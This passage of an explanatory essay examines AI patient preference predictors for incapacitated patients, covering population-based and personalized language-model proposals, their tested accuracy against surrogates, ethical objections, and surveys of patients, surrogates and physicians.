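The task also harms surrogates. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of those deciding for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

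### Learning from similar people, or from the patient

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what a patient wants from what similar people want. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. The researchers would then use the model to find which characteristics go with which choices. A doctor would enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and get an estimate, such as a 75% chance that the patient would refuse a ventilator.

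For S, such a model might indicate that most young women of her background would not want artificial feeding to continue, but S might have been an exception. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized predictor, a large language model trained further on material by or about the patient. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. Developers could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times.

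The result would be what they call a "digital psychological twin", which doctors and relatives could question about the current situation. Earp and colleagues also want it to predict how sure the patient would be and how much the patient would want relatives involved. The two proposals can be combined, for instance by training the model first on survey data and then on the patient's own writing.

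### What the tests found

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple forerunner of the population-based predictor in 2007. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. They compared its predictions with those of surrogates in scenarios from earlier studies.

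*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to train three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and the third added information about the person's preferences. The study compared the models with participants' partners.

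In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and asked it to predict others. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier report of this work, describes 50 simulated patients, modelled on real ones, who each made 48 choices between two cancer treatments. The treatments differed in cost, expected survival and effects on health.

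| Test | Correct predictions | Correct predictions by surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, life-saving treatment (2007) | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Swiss models, CPR (2025) | Up to 70.6% | About 58% |
| GPT-4, cancer treatment (2026) | 70.5% | Not tested |

The surrogates in the first row did better than the 68% in the review, probably because the scenarios were easier. Even so, people who knew the patient did no better than a rule based only on the patient's prognosis.

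This partly reflects how similar many people's answers are. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of 5,373 older Americans that 69% would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. Someone who always predicted refusal in those situations would therefore be right at least 69% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A predictor should have to do better than always guessing the most common answer, not just better than chance.

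The Swiss result is the best evidence that a model can outperform a partner. The 58% figure comes from the podcast Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, which adds that many partners answered "I don't know". If those answers were counted as errors, partners who made a prediction were right more than 58% of the time. Code & Cure also reports that details such as age and sex were stronger predictors than people's stated values, which counts against the idea that a predictor needs to know the individual.

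GPT-4 was right 53% of the time after seeing five of a patient's choices and 64% after ten, with little improvement after that. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, points out that the earlier accuracy of about 70% came from patients with similar preferences. It was still unclear whether a model could predict how one patient differs from another, which is the purpose of personalizing it.

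By April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested the full personalized predictor. That month, its proponents replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people based on long interviews with them. The models matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The models' accuracy was lower than 85%, because people don't repeat all their own answers. If people repeated 80% of them, for example, the models would have matched 68%. The survey was also not about medical care.

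### Is accuracy enough?

Even if a predictor clearly outperformed relatives, critics would have reasons not to trust it, some of which also apply to relatives.

Preferences can change, especially with illness. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping et al., 2024) surveyed 400 German physicians. One wrote that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while people with disabilities often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A model trained on S's emails would learn what she thought when she was healthy.

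Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also depend on old memories and that written instructions may be years out of date, whereas a model could use data from the last few weeks before the patient lost capacity. This reply addresses gradual changes of mind, but not a change that the illness itself would have caused. Relatives cannot observe that change in an unconscious patient either, so the problem applies to anyone who tries to predict the patient's wishes.

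A stated choice may also be poorly informed. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who studied older adults in the Swiss part of the same European survey, warn that people often know little about how many patients survive CPR. Someone who overestimates the survival rate may ask for CPR, then feel differently after learning the actual rate. Other choices reflect distrust of hospitals. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. An accurate predictor could therefore repeat choices that these patients might not have made in a hospital they trusted.

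The proponents accept that a predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, rather than what the patient would have said. For example, it should not reject injected drugs just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but the tests so far score predictions against people's stated choices. If a person's choice rested on a false belief about CPR, a model that correctly discounted that belief would get a lower score. Somebody also has to decide which values are deeper, and another of the German physicians pointed out that irrational decisions can be legitimate too.

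Many patients want their families to help make these decisions, and critics fear that relatives will struggle to challenge a machine's definite answer. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional for families unless the patient was known to want it, and would leave people responsible for the decision. They add that relatives already have to justify disagreeing with doctors, and that a surprising prediction might lead them to ask whether their own needs are influencing them. They also cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know their wishes.

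Making the predictor optional protects relatives who choose not to see its prediction, but it does less for a daughter who sees it, disagrees and then has to live with having overruled it. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's confident wording could lead people to give its predictions too much weight, and suggest that its output should include how uncertain the prediction is.

The hardest objection is that a prediction doesn't capture the patient's own reasons. If most women like S would refuse artificial feeding, that is evidence of what S would want, but she would be unlikely to give it as her reason for refusing. The worry resembles uniqueness neglect, except that here the patient can no longer point out what the system has missed. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss models, argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the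 patient's own reasoning.

Earp and colleagues reply that we do not demand this of relatives. A husband who correctly remembers what his wife wanted, but not why, has still helped her. The personalized predictor would also draw on the patient's own words. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which the patient, John, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. John's family could read the email and consider whether something he wrote in sadness decades ago should decide his care. They would need to, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its prediction.

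### Who would accept it, and in what role

Howard and colleagues cite a survey that asked over 1,100 patients at a Washington hospital about the population-based version. If they lost the ability to decide, 79% would want doctors to use it in some way and 15% would not. Most wanted it in a supporting role:

- 54% wanted their family to receive the prediction and then decide
- 18% wanted doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected
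- 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected

When the survey first introduced the predictor, only 55% of respondents thought it sounded like a good idea. The questions in between mentioned that the predictor might reduce their family's stress or help them get the treatment they wanted, which may have increased support. About one in six respondents skipped the question about their own care.

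Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But nearly all thought the surrogate should decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals might otherwise use it to deny patients expensive care. Several thought it would help other people but not themselves because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted, though research on surrogates' accuracy suggests that some of them were mistaken.

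Patients and surrogates both accept the predictor but may disagree about who controls it. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients cared more about getting the treatment they wanted than about sparing their family stress. A patient might therefore want the predictor used even if the surrogate would rather not see its prediction.

The German physicians were more hesitant. They viewed clinical ethics services, in which trained staff help doctors and families think through a difficult case, more favorably. Their most common hope for AI prediction, named by 122 physicians, was that it would speed up decisions. When asked about its risks, 146 mentioned dehumanization, 55 mentioned relying on it too much and 46 mentioned wrong predictions. Greater accuracy would therefore not remove their most common worry, dehumanization.

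All three groups judged an imagined system. The patients and physicians read about predictors that use medical records or data on similar people, and they might react differently to one that uses private messages.

### Trusting a prediction that nobody can check

The question of what S would have wanted may well have a correct answer, unlike the choice between a lung biopsy and waiting, but nobody can ask her. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies cannot confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed through the illness.

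*Should an AI copy of you help decide*, a 2025 news article, reports that a researcher developing models to predict patients' wishes at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later says it was right. Surviving patients are a poor test of predictions that someone would refuse treatment, because anyone whose doctors acted on such a prediction is likely to have died.

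Researchers can instead test a predictor on people who can still answer, as the Swiss team did, but this shows only how often it is right on average. If it is right for 70 of every 100 patients who can't answer, nobody will learn which 30 it got wrong. Doctors might have resuscitated those patients against their wishes, or the patients might have died without the CPR they wanted. The accuracy score would be the same, but few patients would consider the two errors equally bad, and they would not all agree on which was worse.

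Accuracy is therefore necessary for trust but not enough. A patient also needs to know how others will use the prediction, and to have agreed to that use. While still able to decide, a patient could choose which data the model may use, say whether relatives may overrule it, and state which kind of error they fear more. The model could run on a local computer so private messages need not leave the hospital. Howard and colleagues suggest an independent board to oversee such systems, which could reassure people who suspect the real aim is to save money.

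One of the most promising ideas is to have the predictor draft a patient's written instructions in advance, for the patient to correct. Earp and colleagues credit this suggestion to two of their commentators. The prediction is then made while the patient, the only person who can check it, is still able to do so, and the corrected draft becomes the patient's own statement. However, this would work only for people who take the trouble, and decades of campaigns to get people to write such instructions have had limited success.

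Earp and colleagues list several options for patients who never agreed to a predictor, including asking relatives for permission, using only public information and not using a predictor. They do not recommend one, but say that hospitals should begin by following existing law and ethical standards. S is one of these patients. Her husband and parents could consent for her, but they already disagree about what she wanted, and the side that the prediction contradicted could fairly say that she never asked for it.
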